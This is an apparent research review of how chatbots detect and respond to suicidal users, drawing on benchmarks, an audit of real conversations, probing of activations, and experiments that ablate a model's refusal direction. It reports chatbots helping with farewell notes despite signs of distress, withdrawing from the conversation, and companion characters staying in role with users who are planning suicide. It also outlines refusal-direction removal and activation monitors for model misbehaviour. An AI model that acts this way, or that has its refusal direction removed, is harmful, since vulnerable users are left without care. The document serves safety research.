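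Recent models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly. But most were too willing to help with farewell notes, creative writing about suicide and similar tasks, even when the user showed clear signs of distress. Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, told Axios that models are not good at noticing such distress and carry out the request anyway. The user in the earlier example, who has found a home for their cat and wants help with a text to their sister, is making such a request.

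Schwettmann treats this as a failure of recognition, whereas Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues think the models can recognise at least some such messages. Both could be right if models can detect the danger when asked to look for it but don't perform the same computation on an ordinary request. An internal danger signal might then be weak in the conversations where a safeguard would depend on it. A developer would have to test the signal on requests for help with a letter or a story, because good results on open disclosures would be weak evidence that it works on these requests.

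### Acknowledging the risk and withdrawing

Other failures occur after the user has said plainly that something is wrong. For *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025), 43 American therapists and trainees role-played five fictional clients in July 2025, in conversations with OLMo-2-32b, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Each client disclosed seven risk factors, one per message, such as hopelessness, a past suicide attempt or a history of self-injury. The participants put each disclosure in their own words and marked what the reply contained before writing the next one, which produced 829 annotated replies.

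The model nearly always expressed empathy and encouraged the person to seek support. It named a specific service in 41% of replies and invited the person to keep talking in only 14%.

As the disclosures accumulated, the model became more likely to acknowledge the risk, with the odds rising by 62% about every two turns. For example, if the client raised past suicidal thoughts in the first message, the model had an estimated 27% chance of acknowledging them. At that rate of increase, the chance would be about 60% by the seventh message. But the model became much less likely to invite the client to continue. After a disclosure of past self-injury, the estimated chance fell from about 5% at the start of a conversation to 0.8% at the seventh turn.

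A detector that scored this model by its acknowledgements would show improvement, but a user might feel that the model was ending the conversation and stop confiding in it.

Sentio University's *An AI Chatbot Withdrew as Users Disclosed More Suicide Risk* can't show why the model, OLMo-2-32b, withdrew. Every new message added a disclosure, so the effect of more disclosures can't be separated from the effect of a longer conversation. The researchers also used only five of the 5,040 possible orders of the seven risk factors, and only one therapist annotated each reply. OLMo-2-32b performs about as well as GPT-4o mini on academic tests, so current commercial models may behave differently. The team says it chose a fully open model so that other researchers could look for the cause inside it.

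Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues saw a related problem in GPT-4o mini. It often answered disclosures by apologising, saying it couldn't provide the help the person needed, and recommending a professional. About 27% of its replies to suicidal ideation got a middling score, mostly for this reason. When models did name a helpline, it was often an American one, although the researchers were working outside the United States. Someone given a number that doesn't work where they live may not try a second one.

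### The same model in different products

Most people use a chatbot through its maker's own app. Other companies reach the same model through a programming interface and build it into tutoring tools, games or mental health services. In March 2026, Cantor, Huang and colleagues compared the two routes for *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (2026). They put each of 30 questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama 100 times by each route, for a total of 30,000 replies. Clinicians had earlier rated, on a five-point scale, how risky it would be to answer each question directly.

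| Risk of answering | Direct answers, programming interface | Direct answers, app |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | 24.8% | 4.6% |
| High | 80.1% | 48.4% |
| All 30 questions | 77.4% | 62.2% |

On one very-high-risk question, Claude answered directly every time through the programming interface and never in the app. Apps can add moderation rules, standing instructions and ready-made refusals, which companies that build on the model directly don't get automatically. A safeguard that reads the model's activations would likewise protect users only where someone has installed it.

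The apps were not safer in every case. Gemini answered directly slightly more often in its app (76.7%) than through its programming interface (71.0%). ChatGPT answered directly less often in its app overall, but on the six most dangerous questions it gave 35 direct answers out of 600 in the app and only one through the programming interface.

A direct answer can be safer than a refusal. One of the 30 messages was "I am having suicidal thoughts. What advice do you have for me?" Grok answered it directly all 100 times through the programming interface but never in the app. The researchers counted a reply as indirect if it refused, gave a generic safety message or only redirected the person to a crisis service. Whatever Grok's app added seems to have blocked advice for people asking for help as well as answers to dangerous questions.

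Cantor and colleagues tested single messages in English and did not grade how harmful the answers were. Among direct answers to the two riskiest groups of questions, 67.5% included a referral to a crisis service or a professional, which may help, although a user would still receive the information in the answer.

### When recognition doesn't make the reply safer

The clearest evidence that recognising a crisis is not enough comes from Singapore's media regulator and FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran 960 simulated 20-turn conversations with four general chatbots and two companion apps, Replika and Character.AI, all publicly available, and annotated them between May and July 2026. For Character.AI they used three characters, a best friend, a therapist and a "bully cheerleader". A language model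 played six users, from a teenager to an elderly widow, each in one version with suicidal thoughts but no plan and another explicitly planning suicide.

GPT-5.4 graded every turn on whether the reply matched the seriousness of what the user had disclosed. It also flagged nine types of harmful behaviour, such as endorsing harmful beliefs, minimising the problem or acting as a substitute for professional care.

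| Product | Recognised risk, thoughts only | Recognised risk, planning | Five or more harmful flags, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 76.7% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.3% | 100% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 96.7% | 35.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 70.0% | 82.5% |
| Character.AI (three characters) | 61.7–88.3% | 16.7–28.3% | 85.0–92.5% |

Claude and Grok had similar recognition scores at the planning stage, but Grok got five or more flags in every planning conversation. Claude got that many in only 10% of its conversations across both stages. Across the four general chatbots, better recognition was only weakly related to fewer harmful replies (a correlation of −0.165). Even Claude got at least one flag in 46.7% of conversations.

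The companion apps had both problems. When users moved from suicidal thoughts to planning, Character.AI recognized the risk much less often, and more of its responses were flagged as harmful. When users had thoughts but no plan, the apps listened without judgement fairly often, at about 60% of the general chatbots' rate. But they rarely referred anyone to crisis help (5.4%, against 82.9% for the general chatbots). A warm character that stays in its role may be more dangerous to someone planning suicide than a chatbot that is obviously unhelpful.

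These numbers depend heavily on GPT-5.4, which graded the conversations. Six experts reviewed the rubric's definitions, but Liao and colleagues do not report checking the model's flags against clinicians' ratings of the same conversations. Only four of the six accepted the original definition of "substituting professional care", the behaviour that increased most in companion apps at the planning stage, from 2.0 to 5.8 flags per conversation. The researchers add that GPT-5.4 may simply react more strongly to explicit content.

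"Recognition" here also means that the visible reply took the risk seriously enough. A model could therefore score as having missed the risk even if its activations strongly signaled danger. The test shows that a reply can acknowledge danger and still do harm, but it doesn't measure how often a model's activations signal danger that its reply leaves out.

### What happened in 20,000 real conversations

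*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) sampled real conversations with Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. It drew 10,000 from September 2025 and 10,000 from December, all from users who had agreed to share data for research. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, and a fifth has had research funding from the company.

The chatbot Ash can direct a user to crisis services, and a separate classifier reads the user's messages and can show a crisis banner. To find cases the classifier had missed, the researchers ran a grading model four times on each conversation. Two psychologists then reviewed the conversations that the grading model had flagged but the classifier had not.

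They confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-injury in 80 of these conversations. The chatbot had given crisis resources in 77 of them. The other three involved self-injury without suicidal intent. In one case, a user had explained a private code for self-harm and later used only the code. The classifier did not flag it, but the chatbot responded with crisis resources. This somewhat supports the idea, raised in the first section, that a chatbot's processing of the whole conversation contains information that an outside classifier misses.

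The paper gives a failure rate of 0.38%, or three in 800, but this denominator is too large. It counts every conversation that the grading model flagged, including 264 in which the psychologists found no risk. It also includes 456 that the classifier had caught, which the psychologists did not review at this stage. Even if all 456 were genuine, the failure rate would be 0.56%, or three in 536. The three failures make up 3.75% of the 80 confirmed cases that the classifier missed. The classifier alone therefore missed at least 15% of the genuine cases that the grading model found.

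A second check avoids this problem but is small. Clinicians reviewed 600 random conversations without seeing the automated systems' results. They found suicidal thoughts or self-injury in six, and Ash had provided crisis resources in all six. The grading model also flagged all six, and wrongly flagged five of the other 594, a false-alarm rate of 0.8%. With only six cases, the 95% confidence interval for the grading model's sensitivity runs from 54% to 100%, so it could be missing almost half of such conversations.

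About 55% of the grading model's flags in this sample were correct. This looks much better than the first detector in the previous section, partly because 1% of the conversations here involved risk. If only 0.15% did, as in OpenAI's weekly estimate for ChatGPT users, about 15% of the flags would be correct. In September, the researchers reviewed any conversation flagged in at least one of the four runs, and 231 of the 276 they checked contained no risk. They could not keep up with this much review, so in December they required three flags out of four.

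The Ash audit found lower error rates than the simulated tests, but it measured different things. VERA-MH's graders missed 15% to 23% of the most harmful ratings, while the Ash grader missed none of six at-risk conversations. GPT-4o, as a VERA-MH grader, rated a chatbot's behaviour highly harmful when a clinician did not in 3.9% of comparisons. The false alarm rate in the Ash sample was 0.8%. The VERA-MH graders judged chatbots' replies, which is harder than detecting whether a user is at risk, as the Ash grader did. The Ash audit also counted a conversation as safe if the user received crisis resources, so a chatbot that gave a helpline number and then withdrew, as OLMo did, would pass.

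Stamatis and colleagues also ran simulated tests on Ash without its classifier. In the harmful content test, Ash gave harmful answers to 0.4% of prompts about suicide and self-harm, compared with 8% to 44% for six general-purpose models. Ash's rate rose to 10% when the researchers gave an innocent-sounding reason for the request. In two other tests, including one with long attempts to persuade the model, nearly all the systems scored close to 100%, so the tests could no longer distinguish between them.

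The fourth test used the same 30 questions as Cantor and colleagues. Both teams tested Gemini 3 Flash through a programming interface without added instructions, but Cantor and colleagues counted 71% of its answers as direct, while Stamatis and colleagues counted 22%. The teams used different grading prompts and may have reached different versions of the model. Because the set-up can affect results this much, comparing two products using figures from different papers could be badly misleading.

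Ash answered only 5% of the lowest-risk questions directly, such as how many people die by suicide each year, while GPT-5 answered all of them. Ash's low rate may be sensible caution for a mental health app or another kind of avoidance. Other specialised chatbots do not necessarily perform as well as Ash. Scienceline's *Mental health chatbots struggle with suicide warning signs, study finds* (2026) describes a test of 29 chatbots, 24 of them intended for mental health care, in which the specialised ones responded inadequately to suicidal messages.

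### The failures that remain

- Missing indirect signs is mainly a failure of recognition. Models treat a farewell note or a request for dangerous information as an ordinary task. A feature could help if it responds to these messages, but the finding that models can label some of them suggests that part of the problem lies in the response.
- Refusing or withdrawing is mostly a failure of response. OLMo acknowledged more risk while inviting less conversation, and Grok's app refused advice to people who said outright that they were suicidal. The chatbots that never asked about suicide in the VERA-MH test may have missed the risk or may have noticed it and said nothing. Where the chatbot has already noticed, a stronger danger signal would not be enough, and the fix would have to change what the model does next.
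- Inaccurate help is a failure of response. A model that knows a user is in danger can still give a helpline for the wrong country, and no internal danger feature contains the right number. The remedy for that is an up-to-date directory. Dangerous factual answers are a separate problem, which may also begin with a missed sign.
- Going along with fiction or role-play can be either. A model may take a suicidal user's story for fiction and nothing more, which is a failure of recognition. A companion character may acknowledge the danger and stay in its role, which is a failure of response.

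## What language models represent internally about suicide and self-harm

When a chatbot helps with a farewell note without asking any questions, its activations may contain no sign of the danger, or they may contain one that does not affect the reply. Researchers can look for such a sign by reading the activations without changing the reply. So far they have mostly studied small models and social media posts, and the results depend heavily on which texts they compare.

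### The first search for suicide features

*pSAE-chiatry* searched 25 layers of Gemma-2-2B with sparse autoencoders and used psychiatric expertise to decide which features related to mental health. It found 29 features for suicide and 42 for sadness, but none for mania or paranoia.

The count of 29 probably overstates how many distinct concepts the model has. Researchers usually train a separate autoencoder for each layer, so the same concept can be counted many times, and 29 features over 25 layers is little more than one per layer. The count also depends on judgement, since another psychiatrist might leave out a feature for news reports about suicide or include one for hopelessness.

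In one comparison, one of the suicide features activated more strongly on prompts about suicide than on prompts about homicide. Both kinds of prompt involve violent death, so the feature probably responds to something more specific. But the comparison doesn't show whether the feature distinguishes suicide as a topic from a user in danger. The student's suicide prevention essay from the first section might activate it as strongly as a user disclosing suicidal thoughts.

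The author thought the missing mania and paranoia features suggested critical gaps in the model's ability to handle complex symptoms. That is possible in such a small model, but the autoencoder may have missed features that the model does have. An autoencoder has a limited number of features, and training assigns them to whatever reduces the average reconstruction error most. If a concept appears in a share $p$ of tokens, and a feature for it would reduce the squared error by $g$ in each of those tokens, the feature lowers the average error by $pg$. Suppose signs of sadness appear in one token in 10,000 and signs of mania in one in 10 million. If $g$ is the same for both, the sadness feature lowers the average error 1,000 times as much, so a mania feature might never form even if the model represents mania clearly. Ghanadian and colleagues similarly warn that a sparse autoencoder may not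 recover the features a model uses.

A feature can also have a label that nobody thinks to search for. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, lists one in the older Gemma-2B that GPT-4o mini labelled "metrics related to mental health struggles, particularly depression and PTSD". A feature that responds to manic writing might have a label about sleepless nights or grand plans.

Sofroniew and colleagues describe a test conversation with a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which a user strung technical terms together into nonsense. The "afraid" direction became active while Claude considered, in its written reasoning, whether the person had disorganised thinking. A model can therefore react to a possible psychiatric symptom without having a feature named after it, although in this case reading the reasoning would have shown the same thing.

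A probe could help show whether Gemma lacks information about mania or the autoencoder missed it. If a linear classifier trained on Gemma's activations could tell first-person accounts of mania from accounts of ordinary excitement, the model would have the information and the autoencoder would have missed it. If the classifier failed despite plenty of good examples, the model would be more likely to lack the information.

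### Probing self-harm posts layer by layer

Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026), in *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, trained probes of this kind for self-harm on four open models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using two collections of social media posts. Annotators marked the posts in the first collection, X-Sensitive, for six kinds of sensitive content. The study used 200 of these posts marked as self-harm and 200 with none of the six kinds. It also used 600 posts from the second collection, SH-Detection, half of them marked as self-harm.

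For each post, they recorded the residual stream at the last token after every layer. They then trained a logistic regression on four fifths of the posts and tested it on the rest, repeating this until every post had been in the test set once. They also computed a difference-of-means direction at each layer and measured how well it separated the two groups, using Cohen's $d$, the gap between the average scores divided by their typical spread. If the scores are bell-shaped and equally spread, this converts to an AUROC:

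$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probe columns below show each model's best layer, and the direction columns apply the formula to Cohen's $d$ at the same layer.

| Model | Probe, X-Sensitive | Probe, SH-Detection | Direction, X-Sensitive | Direction, SH-Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
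| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.80 |

The three larger models are too close to rank on X-Sensitive, because their scores varied by 0.04 to 0.05 from one test set to another. The gap between the two collections is much bigger and matters in practice. Under the same bell-shaped assumption, at a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of other posts, a probe with an AUROC of 0.97 catches about 85% of self-harm posts, while one with 0.82 catches about 36%. At 0.5%, a more realistic limit because crises are rare, they catch about 53% and 10%.

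The researchers attribute the gap to figurative language in X-Sensitive and cleaner labels in SH-Detection. On X-Sensitive, the probes mostly missed self-harm posts that used metaphors, discussed law or news, or referred to popular culture. Most of the posts they wrongly flagged were mental health advocacy, posts that opened with a content warning, or descriptions of someone else's crisis.

A crisis safeguard would count some of these errors differently. The annotators labelled each post by topic and did not assess its author. A probe that misses a post about a court case is marked wrong if the post has the self-harm label, though its author may be in no danger. Someone describing a friend's crisis may need advice on helping the friend rather than a question about their own suicidal thoughts. The missed metaphors are more worrying, because people in danger often hint at it. Labels are also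 uncertain when a post is very short. One SH-Detection example labelled harmless reads "done with the stress", which could be relief after an exam or the beginning of a disclosure, and a chatbot could ask the user which they meant.

The best probe was always at the last or second-to-last layer. This is convenient for detection, but steering there leaves almost no later layers to turn the change into a different kind of reply. In Llama 3.2-3B on SH-Detection, the difference-of-means direction separated the groups best at layer 14 of 28, while the probe kept improving until layer 27. A developer might therefore need to probe one layer and steer at another.

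Using a direction from one layer to steer at another is risky because the direction rotates between layers. The average cosine between the directions at neighbouring layers was 0.76 to 0.92, a turn of about 23 to 41 degrees per layer. Between the first and last thirds of the network, the average was only 0.14 to 0.38. With a cosine of 0.25, a push of 10 units along the early direction moves a late activation 2.5 units along the late direction and 9.7 units perpendicular to it, which may change other things the model represents. The early and late directions are still somewhat related, since two random directions in Gemma-3-4B's 2,560 dimensions would usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. But anyone who wants to steer the model would have to find the direction again at the layer they intend to change.

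Gemma-3-4B's probes were among the best, but its difference-of-means direction was the worst of the four on both collections. The researchers think its self-harm signal is spread across many dimensions. A linear probe also uses a single direction, but unlike simple subtraction, training can discount dimensions that vary for unrelated reasons. Steering Gemma along the difference-of-means direction would probably change a good deal besides self-harm.

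### Which users a detector might miss

A detector can perform well on average and still work badly for some groups. Ghanadian and colleagues looked for signs of this in two versions of ALBERT, a small language model that they trained to classify suicide risk. ALBERT doesn't write replies, so the results apply to detectors and not directly to chatbots. They trained one version on the University of Maryland's collection of Reddit posts, and the other on 30% of that data combined with synthetic posts that ChatGPT wrote to cover neglected topics.

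For each risk factor, the researchers averaged the autoencoder's feature strengths separately over synthetic test posts about that factor and over unrelated Reddit posts. They measured the distance between the two averages as one minus their cosine similarity. A distance near zero means that the two sets of posts activate almost the same mix of features on average.

| Topic | Maryland data only | With synthetic posts |
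|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 0.015 | 0.199 |
| Bullying | 0.019 | 0.206 |
| Racism | 0.024 | 0.239 |
| Anxiety | 0.049 | 0.268 |
| Financial crisis | 0.213 | 0.524 |
| Hopelessness | 0.217 | 0.200 |
| Unemployment | 0.903 | 0.824 |

In the version trained only on the Maryland data, a message about fear of deportation would probably produce activations much closer to those of ordinary posts than a message about losing a job would. If the detector relies on these features, it may be worse at recognizing crises among immigrants and people facing racism or bullying.

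Ghanadian and colleagues suggest that topics that are rare in the training data end up less distinct. This fits immigration and racism, but not anxiety or financial crisis. They describe anxiety as common in such data, yet its distance was only 0.049. Financial crisis, which they describe as underrepresented, was among the most distinct topics before they added any synthetic posts. Anxiety may be hard to separate because many people who aren't suicidal write about it.

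The benefit of the synthetic posts is also uncertain. In the test, all the topic posts were synthetic and the comparison posts were real. A model trained on ChatGPT's writing could have learned to tell them apart by style, which would increase the distance between them for nearly every topic even if the model represented no topic more clearly.

Distance also doesn't measure how many people a detector misses. The classifier may recognise a suicidal post about immigration from other clues, or ignore a feature even though it is distinct. The researchers acknowledge that their measure can't show which features affect the prediction. A developer would need to report sensitivity separately for each group, because overall sensitivity can be high even when the detector misses many people in one group. If 5% of the people in danger write about racism or immigration, and a detector catches 60% of them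 and 90% of the others, its overall sensitivity would still be 88.5%.

### Representing a user's feelings and the danger they are in

Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, tested whether a language model's activations could be used to tell which emotion a text expresses, such as whether someone writing about a debt is annoyed or desperate. They trained probes to sort about 400,000 Reddit-style texts into six emotions and a neutral class. Another model, Qwen3-32B, labelled the texts and rewrote or invented many of them, so the probes' accuracy measures how often they agree with Qwen3-32B.

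Each model was also asked to name the emotion itself. Qwen3-0.6B got 51% right, while a probe on its activations got 72%. For Qwen3-8B the figures were 79% and 81%, so the gap almost disappeared in the larger model. This counts against the idea that larger models contain a lot of emotional information that they can't express. But the models were answering a direct question about emotion, whereas the worst failures in the previous section came when the user had asked for something else.

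Wrapping each text in chat markers and retraining the probe raised its accuracy in Llama 3.2-3B from 71% to 77%. A probe trained on bare social media posts may therefore need retraining before it works well on conversations.

*TEMPER* (2026) tested how emotional wording affects mathematical reasoning. It held the subject constant by using 900 quantitative problems in original, emotional, neutralised and paraphrased versions. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the emotional versions shifted final-layer activations three to four times further than the other rewordings did, and a linear probe identified the emotional versions almost perfectly. This is good evidence that activations carry tone as well as topic, but it is less relevant to someone in danger who writes calmly.

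Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 two versions of a cheerful message in which the user said they felt great. The versions differed only in one number, a quantity that was safe in one and life-threatening in the other. Early layers showed no clear difference, but in later layers the "terrified" direction was much more active for the dangerous number, even on the user's own words. Since the user's tone was the same in both versions, the direction must have been tracking the danger in the situation.

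A safeguard would need a similar ability to notice that a user who has found a home for their cat and wants help with a text to their sister may be suicidal. But this case is harder because the model must infer the user's intention from several facts that are harmless on their own, whereas the message in the demonstration stated the dangerous quantity. The demonstration also used hand-written examples, so it doesn't provide an error rate.

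In other examples, later layers carried context forward. When a user said their marriage was going badly and then described an anniversary party, the "happy" direction was less active than when the same description followed news that the marriage was going well. When a message described two people in different moods, a later reference to one of them reactivated that person's emotion and not the other's. This gives a model some of the information it needs to distinguish a worried friend from the person in crisis, which the small self-harm probes often failed to do.

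A detector that reads a model's late layers might miss the danger when a suicidal user denies having suicidal thoughts. In an experiment on ordinary emotions, when a user wrote that they were not feeling an emotion, the direction for that emotion responded to the word in early layers but fell almost to zero in late ones. That is normally the right reading of the sentence, but Obegi's review found that about half of people who die by suicide have recently denied suicidal thoughts. A signal for suicidal danger could behave differently from the signals for ordinary emotions.

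A monitor's reading also depends on where in the conversation it is taken. Across the eight prompts described in the first section, readings at the end of the user's message and just before Claude's answer had a correlation of only 0.11. Social media posts aren't followed by a model's reply, so training a probe on the last token of a post doesn't require it to distinguish danger to the writer from concern in a coming reply. At the last token before a chatbot's answer, the same probe could detect that concern instead of the danger to the user.

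The labels in all of these studies come from annotators, other models or texts written for the experiment. *Metareasoning constraints couple narratives, affect and cognition* is a rare exception, because its participants supplied both the text and the depression scores. The scores come from the PHQ-9, which includes a question about thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting oneself. But the questionnaire covers the past two weeks, and the predictions used an average over everything a participant had written, so this design can't show whether a model's activations would track changes in suicidal thinking within hours.

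### Neurons or learned features

Researchers still disagree about whether to read single neurons or the features learned by sparse autoencoders (see the first section). The answer could change how people search for a suicide or mania feature.

Cammarata bases the case for neurons partly on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, which count a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. By this count, about 90% have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models, and argues that many neurons looked confusing because they had started with one job and taken on related ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it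 yourself". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

If this is right, the missing mania feature becomes easier to investigate, because someone could check every neuron in the network, whereas a sparse autoencoder contains only the features its training happened to find. Africa (2026), in *David Africa's Shortform*, summarises another of Cammarata's claims, that sparse autoencoders mostly found copies of existing neurons, which would mean they add less than their users assume.

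The measurements behind this view are mostly averages over ordinary text. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied in one model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Crisis messages are so rare that the model could become much worse at processing them without noticeably changing that average. The researchers' written descriptions of neurons could also be used to distinguish passages that made a neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easy comparison, like distinguishing crisis posts from everyday messages. A more useful test would be whether the descriptions can be used to distinguish a disclosure of suicidal thoughts from an essay about suicide.

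Large models also have many neurons to interpret; inneratom-ai found that the largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 per token to stay within the same 2.9% limit. Even if most of these neurons have a clear function, a judgement such as "this person is saying goodbye" may depend on many of them at once.

Neurons might be easier to steer with. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. The self-harm direction can still rotate, because a difference of means combines the outputs of every neuron that distinguishes the two sets of posts. Early in the network, these neurons may respond to particular words, while later ones may respond more to what a post means.

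Trained classifiers usually beat single neurons at detection, though single neurons chosen without labelled examples did beat keyword and similarity searches in Shone and Dunlap's tests. Classifiers can also take learned features as their input. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that classifiers using autoencoder features beat those using raw activations or word counts on safety-related tasks, and that the features transferred from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to a 9-billion-parameter one. Those tasks included finding toxic or otherwise harmful text, which is often more explicit than what a person in danger writes.

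Newer tools are designed so that researchers don't have to choose a unit of analysis. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in ordinary words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The descriptions can include things nobody set out to look for, such as a user's gender or occupation when the context reveals it. A description might therefore mention that a user seems to be saying goodbye, even if nobody had trained a probe to detect that. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly require the descriptions to be true, so a developer would have to check a description against other evidence before acting on it. The developer would also have to decide whether a safeguard should infer private traits.

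By December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted from trying to decompose whole models towards research that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). This research includes monitors that read activations, which the team considers more urgent because newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning. These monitors are meant to catch misbehaviour by the model, but developers could adapt some of the methods to look for users in danger. Because the tools are changing quickly, a crisis detector built on any one of them may need replacing within a year or two. A collection of real conversations labelled by clinicians would stay useful for longer, and developers could use it to test each new tool.

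## What happens when refusal is suppressed in replies to suicidal disclosures

The probing studies only read a model's activations. Goel and colleagues also changed them, to see how suppressing refusal affects a model's replies to people who disclose suicidal thoughts. Suppression usually made the replies worse by the researchers' measure, while written instructions developed with clinicians made them much better. Suppression could have helped if the mechanism behind ordinary refusals also made the model turn away people looking for support. That was plausible because developers train chatbots to decline harmful requests, and a disclosure shares much of its vocabulary with a request for help with self-harm.

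A model may refuse to engage with a suicidal disclosure even when it hasn't mistaken it for a harmful request. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. Pushing a model along the harmfulness direction could make it treat harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing it along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing whether it treated the instructions as harmful. In principle, then, a model could detect that someone needs support and still decline to engage.

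### Telling the model what the message is, or how to answer it

Goel and colleagues gave eight models 1,504 posts from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts. They added 1,500 posts from SH-Detection and 243 self-harm posts from X-Sensitive, the two collections in the layer-by-layer probing study. Each model answered every post under four conditions:

- The baseline prompt asked only for a kind, clear and helpful reply.
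- A second prompt added labels. For the Reddit posts, an automatic classifier supplied themes such as loneliness, self-hate and feeling like a burden. For the other posts, the label was the annotators' self-harm mark.
- A third prompt added a clinician protocol without labels.
- A fourth prompt included both.

The protocol has three levels. In a crisis, the model should say it is concerned, acknowledge the person's distress, give American emergency and crisis numbers, encourage contact with someone who can be there in person, and ask whether the person is safe now. The reply should be under about 150 words, without general advice or coping exercises. At the middle level, the model asks about suicidal thoughts and may suggest a coping step. At the lowest level, it helps with what the person asked and doesn't raise suicide unless the post calls for it.

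GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, judged every reply twice without knowing which model or prompt had produced it. The first judgement was whether the reply refused. This included explicit refusals, but also replies that only handed the person on to someone else or offered sympathy that would fit any post. The second used a rubric called RubRIX, which has 29 yes-or-no items about problems such as missed distress, wrong information and overconfidence. A reply counted as risky if the judge flagged at least one item. These are the results for the Reddit posts:

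| Model | Refused, baseline | Risky, baseline | Risky, labels only | Risky, protocol only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 3.3% | 39.4% | 56.7% | 3.1% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 0.7% | 63.9% | 62.6% | 5.0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 21.5% | 49.3% | 59.4% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.4% | 48.8% | 49.9% | 2.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9% | 55.5% | 71.8% | 2.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.9% | 51.7% | 64.4% | 3.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.5% | 26.5% | 26.7% | 2.8% |
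| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.4% | 17.8% | 18.6% | 2.2% |

Even before any intervention, refusal and risk did not go together. MedGemma almost never refused, but the judge flagged its replies most often.

Labels significantly raised the share of risky replies in four of the eight models and lowered it in none. In Llama, refusals also fell from 12.9% to 1.2%. Phi's explicit refusals fell from 9.2% to 1.9%, but its total refusals hardly changed because it more often referred the person elsewhere or offered only generic sympathy.

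Most of the extra flags on the Reddit posts were for inattention. In Llama, the share of replies with an inattention flag rose from 49.2% to 67.2%. This seems odd, because the prompt included a description of the distress. One possible reason is that the prompt also instructed models not to mention the labels explicitly, and a model could comply by avoiding the subject of suicide. The experiment can't separate the effect of this instruction from that of the information.

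The labels had mixed effects on the other two collections. Across all 24 combinations of model and collection, they significantly increased risk in seven, reduced it in five and made no clear difference in 12. The largest increase was for Gemma on X-Sensitive, where risk rose from 24.3% to 67.4%. Flags for inattention fell by about half, but the share of replies with inaccurate information, such as irrelevant support services and unwarranted advice to escalate, rose from 13.6% to 63.2%.

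The protocol alone significantly reduced risk in 22 of the 24 comparisons. The two exceptions were on X-Sensitive, where gpt-oss-20b's improvement was not significant and Gemini's risk stayed at about 17%. When these two models also received the label, risk fell to 2.1% for both.

A likely explanation is that, without a label, the model has to choose the protocol's level itself. X-Sensitive posts are often figurative or ambiguous, and Gemini may have put too many of them at the lowest level. A model could also choose too low a level for the user who has found a home for their cat and wants help with a text to their sister. The message doesn't state a wish to die, hopelessness or loneliness, so a model that applied the criteria literally would help with the text and not ask about suicide. An accurate internal danger signal could help the model choose the right level.

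### Removing the refusal direction

The researchers derived the refusal direction from ordinary instructions, none of which mentioned suicide or self-harm. In the two models that refused most, activations on a disclosure tended to lie further along this direction when the model went on to refuse it. For explicit refusals, the AUROC was 0.73 to 0.90 in Phi-4-mini and 0.88 to 0.93 in Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the collection.

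The direction was less informative about softer refusals in Phi, where the AUROC for all refusals was 0.68 to 0.77. It may also not work in every model. In gpt-oss-20b, the AUROC was 0.83 on the Reddit posts but 0.49 on SH-Detection, which is no better than guessing. Each of these two figures is based on only about 20 refusals. MedGemma and Qwen refused too rarely to be tested.

To test whether the direction causes refusals as well as predicting them, the researchers ablated it in Phi and Llama. For each model, they took every post it had refused and a similar number it had answered, then generated new replies with and without the ablation. Refused posts are overrepresented in this sample, so the percentages below would be different for disclosures in general.

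| Posts and model | Refused | Named the risk | Risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, Phi | 35.3% → 18.6% | 49.8% → 38.4% | 44.7% → 71.4% |
| Reddit, Llama | 34.0% → 0.3% | 73.7% → 52.6% | 48.2% → 71.9% |
| SH-Detection, Phi | 37.4% → 14.1% | 55.4% → 40.6% | 35.3% → 59.7% |
| SH-Detection, Llama | 29.6% → 0.7% | 74.3% → 61.6% | 31.0% → 48.6% |
| X-Sensitive, Phi | 39.9% → 10.1% | 33.3% → 18.1% | 26.8% → 42.8% |
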